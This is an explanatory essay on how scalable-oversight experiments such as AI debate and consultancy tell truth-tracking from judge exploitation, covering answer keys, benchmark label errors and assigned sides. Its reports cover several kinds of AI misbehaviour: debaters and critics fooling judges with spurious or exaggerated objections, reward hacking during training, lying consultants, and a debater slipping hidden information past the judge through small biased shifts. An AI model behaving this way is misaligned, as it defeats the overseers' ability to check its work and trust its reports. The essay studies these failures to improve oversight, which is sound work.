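# Telling truth-tracking from judge exploitation in scalable-oversight experiments

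## What an oversight experiment measures, and what a win can hide

Scalable oversight is the set of methods that let a weaker supervisor, human or AI, give reliable feedback to a more capable AI. Developers train AI models partly on feedback. A person or another model marks each answer good or bad, and training makes answers like those marked good more common. This works only if the supervisor can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) want supervision that still works when models know important things their supervisors don't, or try to mislead them.

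Sometimes a supervisor has too much to read. In 2026, investigators from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had to work out what a swarm of AI agents had done during a hack known as the Hugging Face incident. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, so the investigators used other AI models to help read them. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, put the cost at roughly $400,000 and say it remained unclear whether the AI models had reported truthfully on the agents. A supervisor can also miss a flaw in a short answer if the flaw is subtle enough. But a supervisor who would never find the flaw alone may well recognise it once somebody points it out, and debate tries to make use of this.

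### One photograph, two protocols

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AIs to find faults in each other's answers. In a debate, two AIs argue against each other before a judge, the person or model that reads the arguments and gives the verdict. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could take the AIs' place in a toy version. Both debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. The debaters can say anything they like and draw rectangles to point to parts of the photograph. Each can also show the judge one pixel, which neither can fake.

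Suppose the photograph shows a cat. Alice, arguing for "cat", draws a thin rectangle and says that the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob, who has to argue for "dog", can't admit this, so he says the green is a blade of grass and the dog is playing on a lawn. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Now Bob needs a second lie that fits with the first. They continue until they disagree about one pixel and Bob has run out of plausible stories. Alice uncovers the pixel and wins. The judge reaches the right verdict after seeing almost none of the picture. In informal play, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game once the players knew how to play.

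Removing Alice leaves a consultancy, the one-sided comparison, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. A consultant assigned to argue for "dog" might say there is a blade of grass in the middle of the picture and uncover a green pixel as proof. The pixel is real, but it belongs to the cat's eye. The judge could ask about the top of the rectangle but has no particular reason to, and nobody else in the conversation has a reason to challenge the claim.

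*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline and ran both debate and consultancy with human debaters. The questions were about a science-fiction story that the judge couldn't read, apart from short quotes that the debaters chose to reveal. The consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The comparison matters outside the laboratory because consultancy resembles how most people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer as the judge in a consultancy.

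### Why a lie might lose, and why it might win

The hope that debate will work rests on one claim by Irving and colleagues, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, a debater who lies loses because the opponent has the easier job. Since training rewards winning, both AIs should gradually learn to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The claim is empirical, and Irving and colleagues say it may hold in some settings and fail in others.

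They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. Let $H$ be a judge that can only run quick checks. Alone, the judge answers a question $q$ by computing $H(q)$. A single AI can supply an argument $x$ for the judge to check, which lets the judge answer questions of the form $\exists x\, H(q,x)$, meaning that some argument passes the check. With an opponent, the condition becomes $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$, so Alice needs an argument that passes whatever reply $y$ Bob makes. Each further round adds another quantifier. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never makes a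 mistake in its check, and neither assumption holds for real debaters and judges.

Irving and colleagues' one machine experiment gives the hope some support, but also a good example of the opposite worry. Two AI players saw an image of a handwritten digit. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns uncovering lit pixels for an AI judge. From six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the players chose the pixels and the liar had to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies clustered on 8 and 9, so that a 4 could pass for a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the rules caused this, because an honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing dark pixels where an 8 has a stroke, but the game only let players uncover lit ones.

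An AI trained heavily to win might learn to find blind spots like that one. Irving and colleagues concede that training a superhuman AI to be convincing sounds a lot like training it to deceive. Michael and colleagues point out that ordinary training on human approval teaches a model to *sound* truthful if people can't tell its true outputs from its false ones. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were already reliably more persuasive than human experts, including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Coached experts could tie with an AI held to human speed and message length, so much of the advantage seems to come from producing a lot of information quickly, which a debater on the wrong side can presumably do too.

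In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. An experimenter therefore can't tell from an AI's higher win rate alone whether the judge has become more accurate, and has to find out why the AI is winning.

### Two debaters that both win 70% of the time

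We can separate the explanations with a thought experiment. Suppose Alice has won a debate by arguing for "cat", and we then change the correct answer by putting a dog in the photograph. The judge, the debaters, their assigned sides, the speaking order and the word limits stay the same, but the arguments may change because the evidence has changed.

Truth-tracking means that verdicts, or trained behaviour, change with what is correct. If the verdicts track truth, Alice would now lose, since she is still arguing for "cat". Judge exploitation, also called judge hacking, means winning the judge's approval through features unrelated to correctness. In that case Alice would keep winning, because whatever won her the first debate, perhaps a confident tone or the last word, is still there after the switch.

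A win rate, the share of debates in which the judge sides with a given debater, doesn't distinguish truth-tracking from judge exploitation. For example, two debaters might each argue 200 questions against the same opponent, defending the right answer on 100 and the wrong answer on the other 100.

| | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Win rate | Judge's verdict correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 95 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 70% | 75% |
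| Debater B | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 70% | 50% |

Both debaters win 140 debates. Debater A wins mostly when it argues for the correct answer, while Debater B wins equally often with either answer, so a judge listening to Debater B is no more accurate than a coin toss. The last column shows judge accuracy, which can be calculated only if the correct answers are known.

Debater A isn't a good example of truth-tracking either, because it still persuades the judge of the wrong answer 45 times in 100. A judge who never made mistakes would give every debater here a 50% win rate, since each holds the right answer half the time. A win rate well above 50% means that a debater is getting verdicts it shouldn't, or that its opponent is failing to win debates it should. Most real debaters probably fall somewhere between A and a pure exploiter, so it is useful to ask how much of their success would remain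 after the switch.

### Testing while somebody still knows the answer

Scalable oversight is for questions whose answers nobody can check, but filling in the table requires someone who can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called "sandwiching", in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The experimenter picks a task where the AI is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The less capable group has to get good work out of the AI without the experts' help.

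Bowman and colleagues describe the procedure using Cotra's example of medical advice. People with no medical training try to get sound advice from a model that has absorbed a lot of research and a lot of unreliable material. They can't consult clinicians or the medical literature. They stop when they are convinced they have succeeded, and clinicians then evaluate the result. Everyone may later be in the non-experts' position, with a capable, untrustworthy AI and no sure way to check it. In the experiment, however, the clinicians' evaluation shows whether the non-experts were fooled.

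In their own trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with ground-truth labels, which are trusted correct answers hidden from the participants. Participants who could chat with an AI model beat their own unaided scores by up to 36 percentage points, and on both sets of questions they also beat the model working alone. Each task had only five participants, and the analysis dropped one from each because that person had outscored the model unaided, whereas sandwiching requires participants who are less capable than the model.

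Most debate experiments follow the same plan as Michael and colleagues, who made their judges non-experts by hiding the story from them. This is easy to do and works with any reader, but it replaces an AI that thinks better than the judge with one that only knows more. A judge might cope with an AI that knows more but not with one that thinks better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) kept the gap in ability instead. They trained a Google model on mathematics problems with a smaller Google model as judge, and used the answer key only for scoring. They expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the training of the next.

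The weakest part of the case for sandwiching experiments is the assumption that success in them carries over to questions no expert can mark. Cotra thinks a method that works for people at several levels of ability, on several kinds of task, has a good chance of still working just past the level of the best experts. That seems reasonable for a small step. It is much less reassuring about an AI that behaves well because it is being tested, and Cotra grants that the proposal isn't designed to catch one.

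### Verdicts, answers and arguments

An experimenter with an answer key still has to decide what to score, and one option is the judge's verdicts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. Debate evidently helped these judges, but 57.6% on a two-way choice is still a poor basis for trusting any single verdict.

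Somebody who wants to train a better AI cares more about the answers it gives. Kenton and colleagues trained one player, Alice, to solve problems and another, Bob, to attack her solutions, and after training they kept only Alice's solutions. The judge's approval is a bad guide to whether those solutions are correct. When they trained Alice without Bob, approval kept climbing while the share of correct solutions rose and then fell. Answers can also improve while verdicts get worse. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solutions became more accurate even as the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

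The honesty of the arguments is another separate question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, say that the protocol can be working correctly even if Bob lies, as long as Alice's solutions are right. Bob did point out real mistakes, but also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the solution had a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. Such critiques may be tolerable for a developer who discards them after training, but they aren't for a person who reads the debate to make up their own mind.

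Manipulation is possible even when the arguments are honest and the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse a mathematical model of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any report that is too far off. The judge has to tolerate small errors, so a debater can shift each report slightly in one direction, within that tolerance, and still win. The pattern of shifts gives the judge information about a question nobody asked. Each report reveals very little, but the total information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

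## Choosing questions whose answers are known but hidden from the judge

Most available questions are unsuitable for these experiments. A usable question needs a trustworthy answer key, and it shouldn't be easy for the judge to answer alone, or a debate has nothing to add. The debaters should know enough to argue about it usefully, but they shouldn't already get every question right, because then no protocol could improve their answers.

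These requirements are hard to meet all at once. Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to look up. GPT-4 answered fewer than 40% correctly, so a judge had plenty of room to benefit from help, but the GPT-4 debaters didn't know enough to build a persuasive argument. Easy questions leave too little room for help. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model in Wells and colleagues' experiment had largely mastered its mathematics problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in an American mathematics competition. Their judge model solved about 66% of these alone, and even a model trained directly on the answer key reached only 77.3%.

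### Keeping the key out of the reward

The debaters' reward must not depend on the correct labels, because the experiment imitates a situation where nobody has them. Kenton and colleagues note that a developer who had the labels would simply train on them and wouldn't need a judge. So if an AI improves with the help of the labels, its improvement isn't evidence of whether the judge can supervise it.

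Labels can also leak in through the experimenter's choices. Suppose accuracy rises during training and then falls, and the experimenter reports the model from the peak. Even though the reward never used the answer key, the experimenter used it to find the peak, which a developer without a key couldn't have done. Khan and colleagues avoided a similar leak when they selected their human judges. They kept people who agreed with other judges and explained their decisions well, and ignored how often those people were right. They also recommend tuning debaters for persuasiveness rather than for judge accuracy. A debater who has to defend a wrong answer sometimes concedes, which makes the judge's task trivial, so tuning for accuracy may select debaters who are bad at defending wrong answers.

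Using labels to train the *judge* is more defensible. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a judge that learns to assess debates by training on questions with known answers. A developer could do the same and then use the judge on questions without known answers. The experiment would have to test the judge on questions it wasn't trained on, preferably of different kinds.

### Hiding the text

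One way to put a judge at a disadvantage is to withhold information. Michael and colleagues took their science-fiction stories from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan and colleagues also used QuALITY, and their stories have a median length of about 7,000 tokens. Several people had answered each question with no time limit, and Khan and colleagues kept only questions that all of these people got right and considered unambiguous. They then reduced each question to two options, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Software checked the debaters' quotes against the story.

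This arrangement has two practical advantages. The judge can be as capable as the debaters, so the experimenter can use the best model available. A long story also usually contains some quotes that seem to support the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues had also tried a weaker judge, Claude 2, with GPT-4 debaters and nothing hidden. Debate didn't help, and they suspected Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments.

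A judge who hasn't read the story may improve only because someone showed it the right passage. Suppose the question is why a captain turned the ship around, and a debater quotes the line where the captain says that fuel is low. The judge now knows the answer without having detected any bad arguments, and a search tool might have helped it just as much. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which suggests that some of the earlier gains came from retrieving evidence.

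Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested judges with and without information hidden from them. When they hid an article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all the judges did best when they read the article themselves. On text questions with nothing hidden, including mathematics and logic, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone, and the weakest judge did worse with debate.

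Khan and colleagues' model judges were right 76% of the time with debate and only 54% with consultancy. Retrieval may largely explain this gap. A consultant can quote the story too, but one defending the wrong answer has no reason to quote the decisive line, whereas debate ensures that somebody does. Retrieval would still be useful, since METR's investigators were in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story. But it wouldn't be good evidence that a judge could follow a difficult proof.

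### Letting the judge see everything

The alternative is to show everyone the whole problem and use a less capable judge. Elasky and colleagues did this with competitive programming problems and with ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles where the solver works out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another. They measured how often each model solved the problems alone.

| Problems | Debater | Solves alone | Judge | Solves alone |
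|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | 73.7% | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | 65.2% | Qwen3-4B | 52.0% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | 67.7% | gpt-oss-20B | 59.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Opus 4.6 | 60.5% | Opus 4.5 | 28.8% |

How much weaker a "weaker judge" is varies widely. The gap is 9 to 13 percentage points on code, but 50 points for the Gemini models on ARC-AGI-2. A model's size or release date is a poor guide to the gap, so it is worth measuring on the actual questions.

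A judge who can see the problem may also ignore the debate and solve it alone, so a correct verdict doesn't show that the arguments helped. In every row, the judge belongs to the same model family as the debater. The two may share blind spots, in which case the debater would fail to point out the errors the judge misses. A person judging a much more capable AI would probably have different weaknesses.

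Ideally an experimenter would use both methods on the same questions. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study came close to this with GPQA. In one version only the debaters had an article that explained the answer, and in the other there was no article.

### When the answer key is wrong

Some of the labels in any large set of questions will be wrong. Suppose each label says either "correct" or "incorrect", a fraction $e$ of them are wrong at random, and the judge's true accuracy is $a$. The judge's verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

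$$m = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

With 5% of labels wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time scores $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.05 = 86\%$, and a perfect judge scores 95%. Differences between protocols are multiplied by $1-2e$, where $e$ is the fraction of wrong labels, so a true improvement of 10 points would be measured as 9. This is acceptable if the experimenter only wants to know which of two protocols is more accurate.

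Errors in the answer key distort measurements of how often the judge is fooled much more. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and the key is again wrong 5% of the time. Of the 900 right answers, 45 will be labelled incorrect, as will 95 of the 100 wrong answers, for a total of 140. A perfect judge would accept the 45 right answers, so it would seem to have been fooled by 32% of the AI's wrong answers, and a researcher would mistake this for judge exploitation.

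The best defence against scoring errors is to check by hand the answers that the judge accepted but that were marked wrong against the answer key. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with AI judges supplying the reward. Some of the models stopped formatting their answers as expected, which could have caused the program that extracted the final number to misread them. In a check of 300 such answers from the affected conditions, the program had misread 17 (5.7%), 12 of them from a single condition, so most of the apparent exploitation was real.

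Label errors that aren't random can do more harm, especially to debate. In early experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues found that the judge endorsed 90% of failing programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the program. They traced this result, which looked like severe judge exploitation, to errors in the tests that served as the answer key. One task asked for a series of dates with both endpoints included. From 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge agreed with them, but the programs failed the test. Another test required three files in one folder to have the same name.

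An automated audit by Elasky and colleagues found at least one problem, most often ambiguous instructions, in 646 of the 1,140 tasks (57%). They argue that such faults hurt debate more than consultancy because a critic gains by pointing out any mismatch between the instructions and the tests, whereas a consultant has no reason to look for one. AI models did much of the auditing and could read the debate transcripts. This seems to have worked well, since they rediscovered nine out of ten bugs that users had publicly reported. But I would hesitate to compare debate with consultancy on questions repaired this way, because the auditors were more likely to notice errors that had come up in a debate.

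Other benchmarks have problems like BigCodeBench's. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) examined 168 benchmarks in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* and found critical problems in over 25.7% of the tasks, although these include ambiguous instructions and broken software as well as wrong answers. Land and M. (2026) found in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that people who build new benchmarks from old ones often copy the wrong labels along with the questions.

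### Which benchmarks are still usable

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) list the benchmarks they considered for their debate experiments and what they did with each.

| Decision | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Dropped for bad labels | BigCodeBench, APPS, OMNI-Math |
| Dropped as saturated | ZebraLogic, ARC AGI, Knights and Knaves, HumanEval+ |
| Kept | CodeContests+, ARC-AGI-2, OlymMATH-Hard, UCMO |
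| Kept after repairing the labels | AnswerBench-IMO |

They call a benchmark saturated when their models did as well on it as the accuracy of the labels allows. Like the perfect judge who scores 95%, these models may have been marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key, so nobody can use the benchmark to measure further progress. The table describes the first half of 2026, and some benchmarks in the bottom two rows will presumably become saturated too as models improve.

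The mathematics sets were a late addition. In their earlier paper, Elasky and colleagues had left out problems graded only on the final answer, because a right answer can rest on unchecked reasoning. In one trial debate, the proposer reached the correct number using a crucial claim it hadn't justified, and the critic didn't challenge it. Grading only the final answer counts that debate as a success, even though the critic failed at its one task. Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment has the same limitation, because its labels show whether Alice's final answers are right but not whether her solutions are sound.

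### A floor and a ceiling

An accuracy of 76% is hard to interpret without knowing how the judge would have done alone and how well anyone could have done. Khan and colleagues measured both for their model judge. Given only the question and the two options, it was right 48% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Given the whole story, it was right 92.5% of the time. We can place any protocol between these two points:

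$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{\text{protocol} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Debate, at 75.6%, closed about 62% of the gap, and consultancy closed about 13%.

Human judges seem to have done even better, scoring 60% alone and 88% with debate. With a ceiling of 89%, debate would have closed nearly the whole gap. But the 89% comes from readers in the original QuALITY study, who answered a wider set of questions, and Khan and colleagues expect that people with the story would score higher on the questions they selected. A ceiling is only reliable if it is measured on the same questions as the judges' scores.

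The judge's unaided baseline is harder to define when the judge can see the problem. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but a judge in these debates only has to say whether someone else's solution is right, which is usually easier. The fairest baseline is therefore the same judge assessing the same solution without any arguments. Elasky and colleagues tested this condition alongside consultancy, and found that the results of both depended heavily on the judge's instructions. In one pairing, simpler instructions cut debate's lead over consultancy from 14.0 to 7.3 points on a score that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight. Debate's score hardly changed, and the lead shrank because the original instructions had made the judge needlessly bad at assessing a consultancy.

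A ceiling is also harder to find when nothing is hidden, since the judge already has full access. In training experiments, researchers often use reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), training directly on the answer key, as the ceiling. In Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment, solutions peaked at 72.6% correct when Alice trained without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with RLVR. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and RLVR. This isn't comparable with Khan and colleagues' 62%, which uses a different floor. RLVR is an approximate ceiling, because a longer or better training run might have gone higher.

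In Wang's study, neither model became detectably more accurate on new problems when AI judges supplied the reward. When trained on the answer key instead, the larger model improved by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably at fault in its case. The smaller one improved by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance, and it may have been unable to learn much in so short a run with any reward. Without this comparison, a reader might blame the judges for both models' results.

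### Keys that record the flaw

A judge can reject a bad solution for a bad reason. The verdict is still scored as correct, but a critic that made up the objection has learned that made-up objections work. Detecting this requires an answer key that records what is wrong with each bad solution.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2026) contains five sets of questions with answer keys, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Some of the flawed solutions contain mistakes that AI models made unprompted. In others, experts or models planted the errors, and experts checked them. Experts marked 382 of the 396 science items as reliable, but only 222 of the 319 medical ones.

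Recognising that a solution was flawed was easier than finding the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the error. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reasons. The best model correctly explained the error in 40% of these, and the human experts did so in 26%. Some of the difficulty may come from the items themselves, since the experts often disagreed with one another.

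Planted flaws may not resemble the ones that a deceptive AI, or one trained to win debates, would produce. The best models may also be too accurate for these experiments. Recchia and colleagues say an experiment needs trusted labels, a weak judge and a model that is better than the judge but still imperfect. The best models they tested already matched or beat individual experts on most of the sets, and newer models will presumably make even fewer mistakes. An experimenter might therefore have to use older models as debaters.

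### Where answer keys run out

Most of these experiments use mathematics, code or grid puzzles because a computer can mark the answers. For the same reason, developers need scalable oversight least in these areas. In their blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton contrast such "crisp" tasks with the "fuzzy" behaviour that people care about, and say that programming involves both. A test can show that a program runs correctly, but not that other programmers can maintain it.

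Kenton and colleagues say methods like debate are most needed for tasks such as summarizing very long documents, doing open-ended research and weighing trade-offs between values. They warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a persuasive or flattering one when there is no objective answer to check it against. If so, experiments with answer keys will tend to overstate how well judges would do on those tasks. Experts could label some fuzzier questions, as they did for the medical and legal items in *FindTheFlaws*, but this is slow and expensive, and it becomes impossible once the AI knows more than the experts do.

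## Making an AI argue for the wrong answer

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions and gets 90 of them right, and the judge agrees with it every time. The judge scores 90% without catching any of the AI's ten mistakes. Many debate experiments prevent this by assigning the AI an answer to defend. The experimenter offers two answers, one of them right, and flips a coin to decide which one the AI has to argue for. A judge who always agrees then scores 50% on average.

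### What agreement is worth

Let $q$ be the share of questions on which the AI defends the right answer. Let $h$ be the judge's chance of accepting a right answer, and $f$ the chance of accepting a wrong one. The judge's accuracy is

$$qh + (1-q)(1-f).$$

A careful judge might accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones.

| | AI right 90% of the time | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who always agrees | 90% | 50% |
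| Careful judge | 88% | 80% |

The careful judge catches seven out of ten wrong answers, but when the AI is usually right, that judge scores lower than one who always agrees with the AI and so catches none. To do better than always agreeing with such an AI, a judge has to be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one.

Something like this happened when Elasky and colleagues let a consultant, Opus 4.6, choose its own solutions to the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The judge, Opus 4.5, agreed with every solution, so its accuracy was about 61%, the share of puzzles that Opus 4.6 had solved.

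Experimenters can fix this by reporting accuracy separately for the questions where the AI defends a wrong answer. They could let the AI choose its answers and sort the results afterwards, but there might be too few wrong answers to learn much from. With 200 questions and an AI that is right 90% of the time, the judge sees only 20 wrong answers. If the judge catches 70% of them, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points. Choosing by coin flip which answer the AI defends gives about 100 wrong answers and cuts the margin to about 9 points.

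### When people know the AI is usually right

Constant agreement is an extreme case, but people seem to lean towards it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the trial by Bowman and colleagues in which people who chatted with an AI model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. Bowman and colleagues had suggested that participants did well partly by cross-examining the model, but the transcripts give some reason to doubt this. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from many subjects, participants did best when they sent no messages. They sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one.

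Recchia and colleagues think many participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers on the rest. This strategy can outscore both the person and the model, even if nobody checks the model's reasoning. Suppose a person faces 100 questions with four options each, knows 40 of the answers, and gets another 15 right by guessing. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person defers to the model on the 60 unfamiliar questions, they get $40 + 0.65 \times 60 = 79$ right together, 24 more than the person alone and 14 more than the model alone. Once the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the advantage over the model disappears, and the person still accepts all its mistakes on unfamiliar questions.

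The evidence for this reading is only a correlation, and hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the trial, which used stories too long for participants to read in the time they had, so they would rarely have known an answer themselves. The reanalysis makes the MMLU result much weaker evidence of oversight, but it doesn't weaken the result from the stories.

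Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half of them also read AI-written arguments for both options. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, so they would have done better copying its answers. Those who also read the arguments reached 73%, statistically indistinguishable from the model's score.

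People had much more time in the second experiment. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that most of its answers were right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also got a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, the participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

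The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. One participant, who had accepted a wrong answer, reported finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI." Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That is plausible, but every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have read the same evidence without it. They may also have researched unhelpful questions. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

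Neither experiment included a debate in which the two sides reply to each other, so these null results are only weak evidence about whether debate would have helped.

### Human debaters on the same stories

The first two studies to test debate on the QuALITY stories also found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer to each question. Each writer also selected up to three short passages as evidence, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story and any supporting material. They did better with the selected passages than with the story alone, but adding the arguments didn't improve their performance further.

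One possible reason was that the writers never answered each other. A second study, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave a smaller group of selected judges five minutes per judgment. Judges who saw only the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

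Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges saw only quotes, which made up 3.5% of the story on average. They could question the debaters after each round and continue as long as they wanted, with a small penalty to their score. Debaters therefore always had to expect another reply. Consultants got twice as much space per turn as each debater, so judges didn't see less text with only one speaker.

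The judges were 84% accurate across 154 debates and 74% accurate across 96 consultancies. The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0 for the consultancies. Judges were scored on the probability they gave to the right answer, minus the penalty for extra rounds. The average consultancy judge would have scored higher by answering "50%" at the start and stopping.

Judges in consultancy were right 74% of the time overall, but human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled them 40% of the time. Since half the consultants were honest, this implies that judges were right about 88% of the time with an honest one. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge was wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate could have quoted. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes a different remedy for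 people who have only one AI to consult. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each of which has a limited chance of passing a false claim, so the AI's eloquence shouldn't matter.

Michael and colleagues think their debates worked because they were longer, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't skim the story themselves. All three probably helped. But the studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments for both sides with no arguments, whereas Michael and colleagues compared them with arguments for one side, which was the wrong side half the time. Debate could easily beat an adviser who lies half the time and still add nothing to a well-chosen set of quotes. Michael and colleagues had no group of judges who saw only quotes, so their result doesn't overturn the earlier ones.

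They also introduced consultancy partway through the project, and the participants changed over the months. The 10-point gap has a p-value of 0.04, so a repeat of the experiment could find a considerably smaller or larger one.

Their judges had no prior opinions about the stories, which makes the task easier than many real ones. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19, on which most people already had views. With sides again assigned at random, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9%.

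### Letting the AI choose its side

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debaters who were assigned a side with debaters who chose one, using AI models as both debaters and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets and reduced every question to one right and one wrong answer.

| Type of task | Question sets | How often the AI's own choice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Article hidden from the judge | QuALITY, BoolQ, GPQA with an expert's explanation | 88% |
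| Text with nothing hidden | MMLU, GSM8K, PrOntoQA, TruthfulQA, GPQA | 84% |
| Images and text | MMMU | 71% |

The nine sets cover topics such as science fiction, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were three weaker models and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the questions with images.

In two of the six protocols, the judge answered alone, with the article in one and without it in the other. The remaining four were consultancy and debate, each in a version with assigned sides and a version with chosen sides. In an *open consultancy*, the AI argues for the answer it thinks is right. In an *open debate*, one debater, called the protagonist, does the same, and its opponent has to defend the other answer.

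When the AIs were assigned sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Kenton and colleagues warn that beating consultancy is a low bar, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. More rounds of argument made no significant difference, and neither did having the debaters pick the most persuasive of four drafts.

When the AI chooses which side to argue, the comparison between open consultancy and open debate depends on how it is scored. Judges sided with the AI's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate, which tended to help their overall accuracy because the AI's choice was usually right. On the questions with a hidden article, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, and the weaker judges did better with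 open consultancy.

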